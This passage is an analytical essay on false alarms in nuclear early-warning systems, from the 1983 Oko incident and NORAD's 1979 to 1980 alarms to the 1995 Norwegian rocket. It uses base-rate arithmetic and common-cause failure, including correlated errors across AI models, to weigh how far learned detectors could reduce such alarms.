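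It is also unclear whether Oko's programmers made a coding mistake or followed the specification exactly. If they made a mistake, the 1983 alarm was partly a case of a broken system. The crew's check found no malfunction, which suggests that the software was running as written and that nobody had written it to handle those lighting conditions.

### How close the alarm came to causing a war

Petrov has a reputation as the man who saved the world. Podvig thinks he made the right call but did not single-handedly prevent a war. In Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure, several more things had to happen before a launch:

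1. Serpukhov-15 passed its warning to the command post of the early-warning army.
2. The army added its own assessment and informed the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces.
3. The Air Defence Forces informed the command centre of the General Staff.
4. If the General Staff judged the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call with the country's leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command".
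5. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against one.

Three levels of command above Petrov could therefore have rejected the warning. He probably did not keep it from any of them, because the first alarm seems to have gone automatically all the way to the General Staff, followed by his assessment. Podvig has found no evidence that anyone higher up was about to treat the reported attack as real.

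The worst outcome Podvig considers possible is a mistaken preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command opened the channels for sending one. Podvig says that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high". A false alarm might therefore have removed an important safeguard, but a launch would still have required someone to believe that nuclear weapons were exploding on Soviet soil.

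His argument depends on the claim that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone. In the late 1960s, a government commission had recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating. One reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so leaders who wanted radar to confirm a satellite warning would have had to wait until the missiles were well into their flight. In the early 1980s the military began moving towards launching while an attack was still in progress, but even then it would have waited for the first explosions.

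Podvig also describes earlier false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official. A simulated Chinese attack went out as real to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile trajectory that it used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the retaliation procedure. The first is only partly reassuring, though, because the early-warning army cancelled the alarm just seven minutes before the supposed impact.

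The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair held a much darker view of Soviet policy. In *Mad Fiction* (2014), he wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning", which allowed it to launch when satellites and radars indicated an attack. He reasoned that a few weapons could have killed either country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, so neither side could risk waiting out an attack, and in a crisis both were ready to strike first.

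The root of Blair and Podvig's disagreement is how much Soviet leaders expected would survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union also built reserve command posts and special rockets that could transmit a launch order if the normal links failed. Leaders who trusted these arrangements did not need to act on a satellite warning. Blair saw the same bunkers and backup systems as signs of desperation.

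Others worry less about procedure than about the Soviet leaders. Chatham House says that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation, though it accepts that Soviet policy was probably to launch under attack rather than on warning. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, described Andropov's distrust of American leaders as profound. An online encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, quotes Kalugin's fear that the leadership might have thought, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first." A rule about waiting for explosions would not have prevented such a decision to start a war.

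Podvig has the stronger case about the night itself because he traces the steps between the alarm and a launch, while Blair's claim concerns Soviet policy in general. But Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting is weak evidence that it did not. His confidence that someone else would have spotted the error is also an inference. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert.

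### The Moon, a falling rocket and a training launch

American radars had misread real objects long before 1983. On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, reported a large missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. Officers at NORAD had reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

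A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of a pulse, and it can get the distance wrong if it sends more pulses before the echo returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo from the Moon, 388,000 kilometres away, takes about 2.587 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent another 64 pulses, the last of them 0.027 seconds earlier. If the computer matches the echo to that last pulse, it places the object about 4,000 kilometres away, well within the range of a missile attack. The designers had not allowed for an object large enough to return a strong echo from about a hundred times that distance. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

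On 3 October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which was used to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up the body of a used rocket in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. According to GAO, this produced a false report of a launch and an impact, and led to a Threat Assessment Conference. The system correctly identified the object as coming down but misidentified its origin. Its designers had apparently not provided for an object on the boundary between orbiting satellites and incoming missiles.

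The alarm of 15 March 1980 involved real missiles, four of which a Soviet submarine force launched from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its training. Early in its flight, one seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States, and NORAD's partners again held a Threat Assessment Conference.

Early in a flight, the system can predict only a range of possible impact points, which specialists call a threat fan. A simple formula shows why it is so wide. If air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored, a missile whose engine stops at speed *v*, while it is climbing at 45 degrees, travels a distance of

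*R* = *v*²/*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 4 kilometres a second the missile travels about 1,600 kilometres, and at 6 kilometres a second about 3,700. While the engine is still burning, nobody watching knows at which speed it will stop.

The designers knew about threat fans, so the March alarm exposed a limit of the system more than an oversight. They had not solved the problem of a harmless launch that looked, for its first few minutes, like one aimed at the United States. Better measurements of a missile's path would narrow the fan sooner, but they could not show that the launch crew was only training.

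### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it and apparently raised an alarm.

Andøya had launched many research rockets, but this four-stage Black Brant XII was much larger than the earlier ones. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of the Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon and coasted into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage resembled a Trident's second stage in speed and height, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the time a Trident would.

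The rocket was heading away from Russia, which should have been evidence against an attack. But its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path might have been carrying warheads meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russian radars before the main attack.

The designers of the warning system had not allowed for a research rocket that resembled a Trident in so many ways. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed its notification procedure. Even a better classifier might have confused the two rockets, but a message to the radar site would have told the operators what to expect.

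Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders in a crisis. Forden and colleagues accepted in 2000 that he had been directly involved. Podvig doubts this in a newer account, because no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2004) reports the Russian military's position that the system worked as it should because it stopped the alarm in time.

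Russia's satellites probably helped, because they were monitoring the American missile fields and would have shown that no land-based missiles had taken off. A study for the Cato Institute counts four false alerts in which warning satellites played a major part. In three of them, including this one, satellite data reassured leaders that another part of the system was wrong. In the fourth, in 1983, the satellites raised the false alarm.

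### A second viewing angle

Oko's designers had expected sunlight to cause some problems. They arranged the orbits so that several satellites could often watch the missile fields at once, which made it less likely that sunlight would blind them all. But every satellite followed the same kind of orbit and looked across the far north.

In May 1984 a new satellite, Cosmos 1546, took up a position in geostationary orbit, where it stayed above one spot on the equator over the Atlantic. It was the same type as the others and also had a grazing view of the missile fields, but from a different direction. According to Forden and colleagues, at least one of the two views would now be free of reflections at any given moment.

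They take the timing of the launch as support for their explanation of the 1983 alarm. Podvig's history of the system weakens that inference. The Soviet Union had registered the satellite's position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and originally said that operations there would begin in 1982. The alarm may have made the launch more urgent, but the plan was at least two years old.

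Podvig also notes that the new satellite was vulnerable to direct sunlight and to reflections from clouds. It was useful because the sun was unlikely to mislead sensors in two such different places at the same time. A second angle would help less against a flaw in the ground software if that software processed the data from both angles. Forden and colleagues report that engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out these rare reflections.

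## Why almost every alarm is false, and what a second sensor adds

There was no attack from January 1979 to June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 Missile Display Conferences in that period, 147 of them about possible threats, and four Threat Assessment Conferences. False data from NORAD's own equipment added perhaps two or three incidents a year.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a thesis by US Navy lieutenant Marsh, contains a longer series of figures, which Marsh obtained from NORAD.

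| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The yearly number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. She also writes that if a sensor site had detected nothing, NORAD's commander would now probably end the process and look for a fault. This change may explain why the Threat Assessment Conferences stopped after 1980. The number of serious alarms therefore depends on the rules for calling a conference as well as on the equipment. Sensor sites did detect something in at least two of the six serious cases, the falling rocket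 of October 1979 and the Soviet training launch of March 1980, although Marsh writes that they detected nothing in any of the six.

Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute writes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) that no comparable figures for recent years are public. He cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the infrared satellites. At that rate, crews must sort through thousands of launches a year.

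### The base rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is under way (*A*) once a warning (*W*) has arrived:

P(*A* given *W*) = P(*W* given *A*) × P(*A*) / [P(*W* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*W* given no *A*) × P(no *A*)]

Take a Threat Assessment Conference as the warning. Assume that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and that the system is almost certain to detect one. Four conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. A year has 8,766 hours, so for any single hour:

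- P(*A*) = 0.001 / 8,766, or about 0.000000114
- P(*W* given no *A*) = 2.67 / 8,766, or about 0.000304
- P(*W* given *A*) and P(no *A*) are both close to 1

The rule then gives 0.000000114 / (0.000000114 + 0.000304), which is about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. Using an hour as the interval doesn't affect the result, because the 8,766 cancels out. Over 1,000 years at these rates, officials could expect one real attack and nearly 2,700 false alarms. Marsh's longer record, with six conferences in seven years, gives about 1 in 860.

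If attacks come once every 1,000 years on average, a warning is as likely to be true as false only if false alarms are equally rare. That is far longer than anyone could test a system. For officials to be 99 per cent sure that a warning was real, false alarms would have to come only once every 99,000 years.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett note in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* that this probability has received little scholarly attention. It also changes with events. RAND, an American research organisation, treats tension between the United States and Russia as an important factor. The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 2.7 a year and varies the chance of an attack.

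| Assumed chance of attack | Chance that the warning is real | False alarm rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 27,000 | 1 per 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 2,700 | 1 per 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 per year | 1 in 270 | 1 per 100 years |
| 1 in 100 during a two-week crisis | 1 in 11 | 1 per 4 years |
| 1 in 10 during a two-week crisis | About 1 in 2 | 2.6 per year |

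An officer who takes a warning more seriously in a crisis is therefore reasoning correctly. But the alarm itself may be no more reliable than the ones that officers dismissed in quieter months, since a bad chip can fail at any time.

### Moving the threshold

A higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed launches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector scores every event, including 3,000 harmless ones a year. The scores of harmless events follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of launches follow one centered on 5, each with a standard deviation of 1.

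| Threshold | False alarms | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 19 per year | 0.6% |
| 3 | 4 per year | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1 per 10 years | 16% |
| 5 | 1 per 1,200 years | 50% |

This detector can reach the target of one false alarm per 1,000 years only by missing about half of all launches. It would still detect an attack by hundreds of missiles, because about half of them would score above the threshold. It might miss an attack by a submarine that fired only one or two missiles at the command posts.

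Officers can also consider the number of missiles, as Petrov did in 1983 when he doubted that a war would start with five. Marsh agrees that a large attack is easier to judge than a single missile. But a rule to ignore small attacks would not have stopped the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

A better detector would move the two curves further apart. If launches scored 8 on average, a threshold of 5 would miss only about one launch in 740 and raise no more false alarms than before.

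Hayes analyzes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the instruction, crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. Commanders who face short-range missiles in a regional war accept more false reports in return for faster warning, but warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". Hayes calls it misleading, "if not delusional", to design a system on the assumption that its information will be unambiguous. The base rate supports him, since even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough.

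In peacetime, the instruction requires an operator in the regional system to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. It also lets the site commander relax this safeguard to one action in a crisis or war.

### What confirmation is worth

A second sensor can reduce false alarms without such a high threshold if its errors have different causes. This is the purpose of dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a high cloud can resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but it does not produce a missile's radar echo. In 1960 the Moon produced a strong radar echo, but it has no rocket exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. Two satellites at different angles, which the 2011 instruction calls stereo coverage, guard against fewer kinds of error because both measure infrared light.

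Call a sensor, together with the computers and links that carry its reports, a channel. If two channels each err with probability 0.001, and their errors are independent, they err together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a fault in shared software. The probability of a joint error becomes

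0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

which is about fifty times as high. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, so reducing the other 95 per cent of errors would hardly help.

Officials can learn much less from a radar's confirmation if some causes of false satellite alarms also mislead the radar. Before any confirmation, the odds that the warning is real are about 1 to 2,670. If an independent radar wrongly confirmed one false satellite alarm in 1,000, its confirmation would raise the odds to 1 to 2.7, a probability of 27 per cent. If the same 5 per cent of false alarms had shared causes, the radar would wrongly confirm about 51 in 1,000, and its confirmation would raise the probability to less than 1 per cent.

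Marsh calculated how often false alarms would overlap by chance. She assumed that satellites and radars together produce one false alarm a year, and counted a second alarm as overlapping if it came within 27 minutes of the first. In a 30-minute missile flight, this leaves at least three minutes of overlap, the least time she thought a retaliatory launch would take. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the yearly probability is 27 / 525,600, and the expected wait is about 19,467 years.

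That comfortably meets the target of one per 1,000 years, but Marsh assumed that the false alarms were independent. If one in 20 had a cause that affected both systems, a double false alarm would occur about every 20 years. The two systems would meet the target only if no more than one false alarm in 1,000 had a shared cause. NORAD's six Threat Assessment Conferences are far too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

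Confirmation is not always available, either. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor counts as "green" once it covers 75 per cent of the threatened area, so a green rating can leave a quarter of that area without a second check. Waiting for the second sensor also takes three to seven minutes, by Marsh's estimate. She estimated that a president who waited would have 14 to 21 minutes left to decide on a response to land-based missiles, but at most three minutes, and possibly none, for missiles from submarines.

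In a crisis, officials might not wait for a second type of sensor to confirm an alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler report in a supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that at times of high tension, a positive indication from one type of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence assessment. The loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action would also count as a positive indication. If officers presumed that an enemy had caused a power cut at a radar site, the power cut could then support a false satellite alarm.

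Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. That definition gives 149 false alarms in 1980, while Marsh's gives two. Her count is the better guide to how often an alarm reached senior officials in peacetime, but it may be too low for a crisis in which those officials required less evidence.

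### Programs that fail together

Researchers can test directly whether programs fail independently by running many of them on the same inputs. They have done so because N-version programming relies on separate teams making different mistakes. In this method, each team writes a program to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran each program on a million more cases and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

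Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. The researchers' statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed on all of the same cases. By chance, the two would be expected to fail together less than once. A system that compared those two programs would have found no disagreement in any of the cases where the Virginia program failed.

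About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common ones.

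The experiment used students, one problem and programs of no more than about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work. The original paper concluded that engineers could not calculate the method's reliability by assuming that the versions failed independently. It advised against using the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but did not reject it. The question matters again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions.

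### Different AI models, the same mistakes

Using models from different companies might seem a good way to obtain independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a version of this idea with 15 language models from five families. Pairs of models judged whether the same statements were true. The researchers measured how often both accepted a false one, which depends on the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between the errors, *ρ*:

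P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With error rates of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.05, this gives the same 0.000051 as the example of shared causes.

In one set of tests, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of the false statements, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

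These models made many errors, so a large share of their joint errors would have occurred by chance. Correlation would matter much more in a warning system with rare errors. If two channels each erred once in 1,000 times and the correlation were 0.26, joint errors would be about 260 times as frequent as if the errors were independent. Nobody has shown that the same correlation would hold at such low error rates.

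Other studies also find that models share errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
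- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

All of these studies tested language models, some of them now old, rather than software that classifies infrared or radar signals. There is still reason to expect similar trouble in missile warning, because no country has recordings of a large nuclear attack, and competing contractors would probably have to train their models on much the same test launches and simulations.

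### One model for two sensors

Data fusion could create a common cause even where the sensors themselves are independent. Suppose that software gives the infrared evidence a score *S* and the radar evidence a score *R*, each from 0 to 10. One design uses separate detectors and confirms an attack only if both scores are above 5. Another uses a single trained model, again with invented weights:

*z* = 0.9*S* + 0.6*R* − 6, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

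It reports an attack if *p* is above 0.5.

| Event | *S* | *R* | Separate detectors | Fused model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear missile | 8 | 8 | Attack confirmed | *p* above 0.99, reports attack |
| Faint missile | 4.8 | 4.8 | Not confirmed | *p* = 0.77, reports attack |
| Sunlight on cloud | 10 | 0 | Not confirmed | *p* = 0.95, reports attack |

The fused model catches the faint missile because it can combine two weak signals, which is the best argument for fusion. But the same arithmetic lets a very strong infrared signal make up for a lack of radar evidence. Training could easily produce weights that allow this. Radars detect a missile minutes after satellites do, so many examples of real launches would include a bright infrared signal and no radar echo yet. A commander who received only the 0.95 figure would not know that it came entirely from one sensor. Engineers could require a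 minimum score from each sensor, but the system might then miss the faint missile again.

Even with better weights, both sensors' reports would pass through one piece of software. If the fusion model itself raised a false alarm once in 10,000 times, the whole system would do so at least that often. Two independent channels that each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 times would both do so at once only one time in a million, which is a hundred times less often.

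In 1980, officers at the other command posts could check some of NORAD's results against data that came directly from the sensors. If a fusion model's output replaced that data, officers would lose this check.

Installing the model at all four posts would not restore an independent check, because identical copies with the same inputs would make the same errors. On 3 June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because different posts had different numbers on their screens. With four copies of one model, a misread signal could produce the same convincing false attack on every screen. For an independent check, each post would need to keep its direct sensor data and a way to read it without the model.

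## Failures that learned components could remove

A learned component can weigh many weak clues at once, which is hard to do with written rules. In a warning system, it might distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight or a forest fire, detect that a circuit has begun to malfunction, and compare satellite and radar reports within seconds. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives, confirm threats faster and help tell warheads from decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that this could give decision-makers more time.

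Software can save only a limited amount of time. Marsh estimates that waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report takes three to seven minutes. Software cannot shorten much of that wait, because the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon. It can shorten the time people spend comparing reports, which in November 1979 was somewhere between one and eight minutes. On 3 June 1980, officers recognised the false counts within two or three minutes, but bomber crews stayed on alert for about half an hour, so faster analysis alone would not have ended their alert.

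### Telling launches from glint and clutter

Militaries publish very little about how well their detectors work, so the best evidence comes from civilian satellites that do a similar job. NASA's search for bolides, or exploding meteors, allows a direct comparison of written rules with a learned component. It uses weather satellites whose cameras watch for lightning at 500 frames a second. Bolides and sunlight glinting off water also appear as brief flashes.

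In *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM*, Smith, Morris and colleagues (2021) began with six written filters for properties such as a straight path. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on events that people had checked. The table gives results for the satellites GOES-16 and GOES-17.

| | Written filters | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
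| Detections that were genuine | 1.6% and 1.3% | 45.9% and 41.2% |
| Known bolides detected | 67.2% and 68.5% | 74.9% and 72.4% |

The random forest raised far fewer false alarms and also missed fewer bolides. Moving a threshold could not have achieved both. Some of the improvement came from three new measurements, including the distance to the point where the sun's reflection should appear. The test period also overlapped with the training data, which probably helped the random forest, but the team counted any bolide missing from its catalogue as a false alarm, which would have worked against it.

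The learned version depended on the written filters, which produced nearly 65,000 detections in just over a year. People sorted through these detections to find most of the roughly 650 confirmed bolides per satellite that the team used for training.

The team also kept only 2 per cent of the harmless events for training and testing, because the full set did not fit in the computer's memory. Suppose a detector tested on such a sample made 100 genuine detections and 2 false ones, so that about 98 per cent of its reports were correct. With all the harmless events restored, it would make about 100 false detections, and about half of its reports would be wrong. Smith's team corrected for this, but less careful testers might not.

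Smith told NASA that by early 2022 four out of five detections were genuine. People still reviewed the detections before publication. *Finding Fireballs in Lightning* (Smith, 2024) describes a later version that adds neural networks as a further stage.

A wildfire detector that runs aboard nine satellites is closer to missile warning in its physics. It uses infrared light at 3.8 micrometres, between the two wavelengths that Oko may have used, and many fires fill only one pixel. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) reports a best F1 score of 0.744. F1 combines the share of detections that are genuine with the share of fires detected. If those shares were equal, about a quarter of the detections would be false and the detector would miss about a quarter of the fires. All 839 scenes in the dataset contained at least one fire,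 so false detections would probably make up a larger share of the total in ordinary use.

Sunglint remains a "persistent failure mode" for this detector, which uses a single wavelength and examines each image without comparing it to earlier ones. Older fire-detection systems filter out glint using written rules and measurements at several wavelengths. Rötzer and colleagues suggest giving the detector more wavelengths or the positions of the sun and satellite. More training would not help where a fire and a reflection produce the same measurements.

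Learned detectors often beat traditional methods on cluttered infrared images. *FSGNet* (2026) reports far fewer false alarms in most scenes, based on a visual comparison of sample images. The advantage can shrink when the scenery changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 learned detectors and tested them across three datasets. SCTransNet, the best overall on one dataset, marked about one false pixel in every six images when trained and tested on that dataset. On images from another dataset, it marked nearly six false pixels per image, about 36 times as many, and the share of targets it found fell from 99.5 to 90.2 per cent.

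Varied training data helped. Detectors trained on the dataset with woods and buildings did well on a dataset of mostly sky images, and some beat detectors trained on those sky images.

Even the lower error rate would be too high for a warning system that treated every marked pixel as an alarm. A satellite that scanned every ten seconds would take 8,640 images a day. At one false pixel in six images, it would produce more than 1,300 false pixels a day, from images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Engineers would still need to check for movement across several scans. The test sets listed in *Na-IRSTD* (2026) are also small, at 200 to 535 images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review from October, still criticises the field for training and testing on the same dataset.

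Results from gas plume detection favour combining learned models with physical ones. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reported that false signals had so far kept fully automatic detection out of operational use. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) described a fully automatic system for an instrument on the International Space Station. A learned model flags possible plumes, and a second program scores each one against a physical model of how the gas absorbs light.

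### Finding faulty equipment

*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) explains that early fault detectors for spacecraft raised an alert when a reading, such as a temperature, left a fixed range. A learned detector can also flag readings that are each within their limits but do not normally occur together.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on records from two European Space Agency missions. Each month the software trained on the previous month's data, without any examples labelled as faults. On the first mission, 85 per cent of its alerts were genuine, but it found only 41 per cent of the anomalies. On the second, the figures were 72 and 62 per cent. The second mission's records contain 31 anomalies and 613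 rare but normal events, so a useful detector has to ignore many unusual but harmless events.

### The false counts of June 1980

An anomaly detector would have needed very little information to flag the false counts of June 1980, because counts that were normally zero jumped to two, 200 and 2,020, and different command posts received different numbers.

But a real attack would also have replaced the zeros with large numbers. A detector trained only on peacetime messages could have reported the change, but it would have needed the main computer's result or the sensor data as a second input to tell a faulty chip from an attack.

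With that input, a simple rule is enough. Checking that each outgoing count matches the main computer's needs no training data and would have caught every false count. NORAD added a similar check after the alarms.

Learning could have helped more with comparisons between command posts. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at other posts did not process data identically, so small differences could be normal. A rule that flagged every difference might have raised too many false alarms. A learned detector could have estimated the usual range of differences from thousands of routine conferences.

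The detector might also have traced the brief false counts of 28 May to the multiplexer before the longer alarm six days later. But NORAD kept no records of false data from its own equipment, so engineers would have had to train the detector only on data from normal operation, as Alcarria and colleagues did. Their results suggest that it could easily have missed the fault.

### Sunlight in 1983

If sunlight caused the 1983 alarm, a learned detector would have needed examples of reflections recorded by Oko's sensors near an equinox. Oko had been on combat duty only since 1982, so its engineers had data from two or three equinoxes in service, plus whatever the earlier satellites had recorded. The designers had also chosen a viewing angle that kept most reflections out, which left fewer examples to learn from. After several years of service, the engineers might have had enough examples.

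A filter based on geometry needs fewer examples. A presentation published by EUMETSAT (2020), Europe's weather satellite agency, describes one for the bolide search. The software calculates where the sun's reflection should appear and draws an ellipse around that point to mark where glints are likely. The team worked out the ellipse's shape from data, and it differs between the two satellites.

Such a filter might not have worked in 1983. The sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon in Montana, and a level surface would have reflected its light upwards at the same angle, far above a satellite near the horizon. Tilting a mirror by one degree turns its reflection by two, so parts of the cloud would have had to tilt by almost 20 degrees to send light to the satellite. An ellipse wide enough to allow for this would have covered a large area, and the system would also have treated real launches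 there as possible glints. A second satellite at a different angle avoids that problem. Neither the filter nor a detector trained on glints would have helped much if the error arose in the ground software.

### The simulated attack of 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 is the hardest case for learned components because it came from an exercise, and a good exercise is supposed to look like a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the displays showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

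No country has recorded a mass nuclear attack, so anyone who wants to train a detector to recognise one has to simulate the examples. If similar simulators produce the training examples and the exercises, an exercise will closely match what the detector has learned to report. Bayes' rule shows the problem when officials must choose between a real attack and leaked exercise data:

odds of attack = [P(data given attack) / P(data given exercise)] × [P(attack) / P(leaked exercise)]

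If the exercise perfectly imitates an attack, the first ratio is 1, and the missiles on the screen don't help distinguish an attack from an exercise. Suppose exercise data reach the live displays once every 10 years and an attack comes once every 1,000 years. The odds that the screen shows an attack rather than an exercise are then 1 to 100. A detector trained only to distinguish simulated attacks from quiet days does not account for exercises, and might give the same data a 99 per cent probability of being an attack.

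A real attack could even get a lower score than the exercise, because simulations reflect their makers' choices. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery (2026)* generated 20,000 infrared scenes because suitable military images were scarce, and adjusted the drones' brightness to keep enough contrast with the background. A detector trained on those scenes could learn to depend on contrast that real drones may lack.

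This argument is weaker for a detector that judges one missile at a time. Satellites observe thousands of real launches a year, so engineers could train the detector on real exhaust plumes and treat an attack as many launches at once. A detector connected to the satellite data would not have raised the false alarm of November 1979. It would have reported no launches, because the simulated missiles entered the system downstream of the sensors. Officers at other command posts already had that information and used it to reject the alarm within minutes.

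Engineers could train a detector to recognise exercises, which may be possible because simulated data are unnaturally clean. But every recording they have of hundreds of missiles being launched at once comes from an exercise. The detector could learn to label any launch that large an exercise, get a perfect score in testing and then dismiss a real attack.

Provenance checks establish where data came from without using a learned component. Each sensor could attach to each message a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The live displays would reject any message without a valid code. The test computers would not have the key, so a simulated attack would fail the check however realistic it was.

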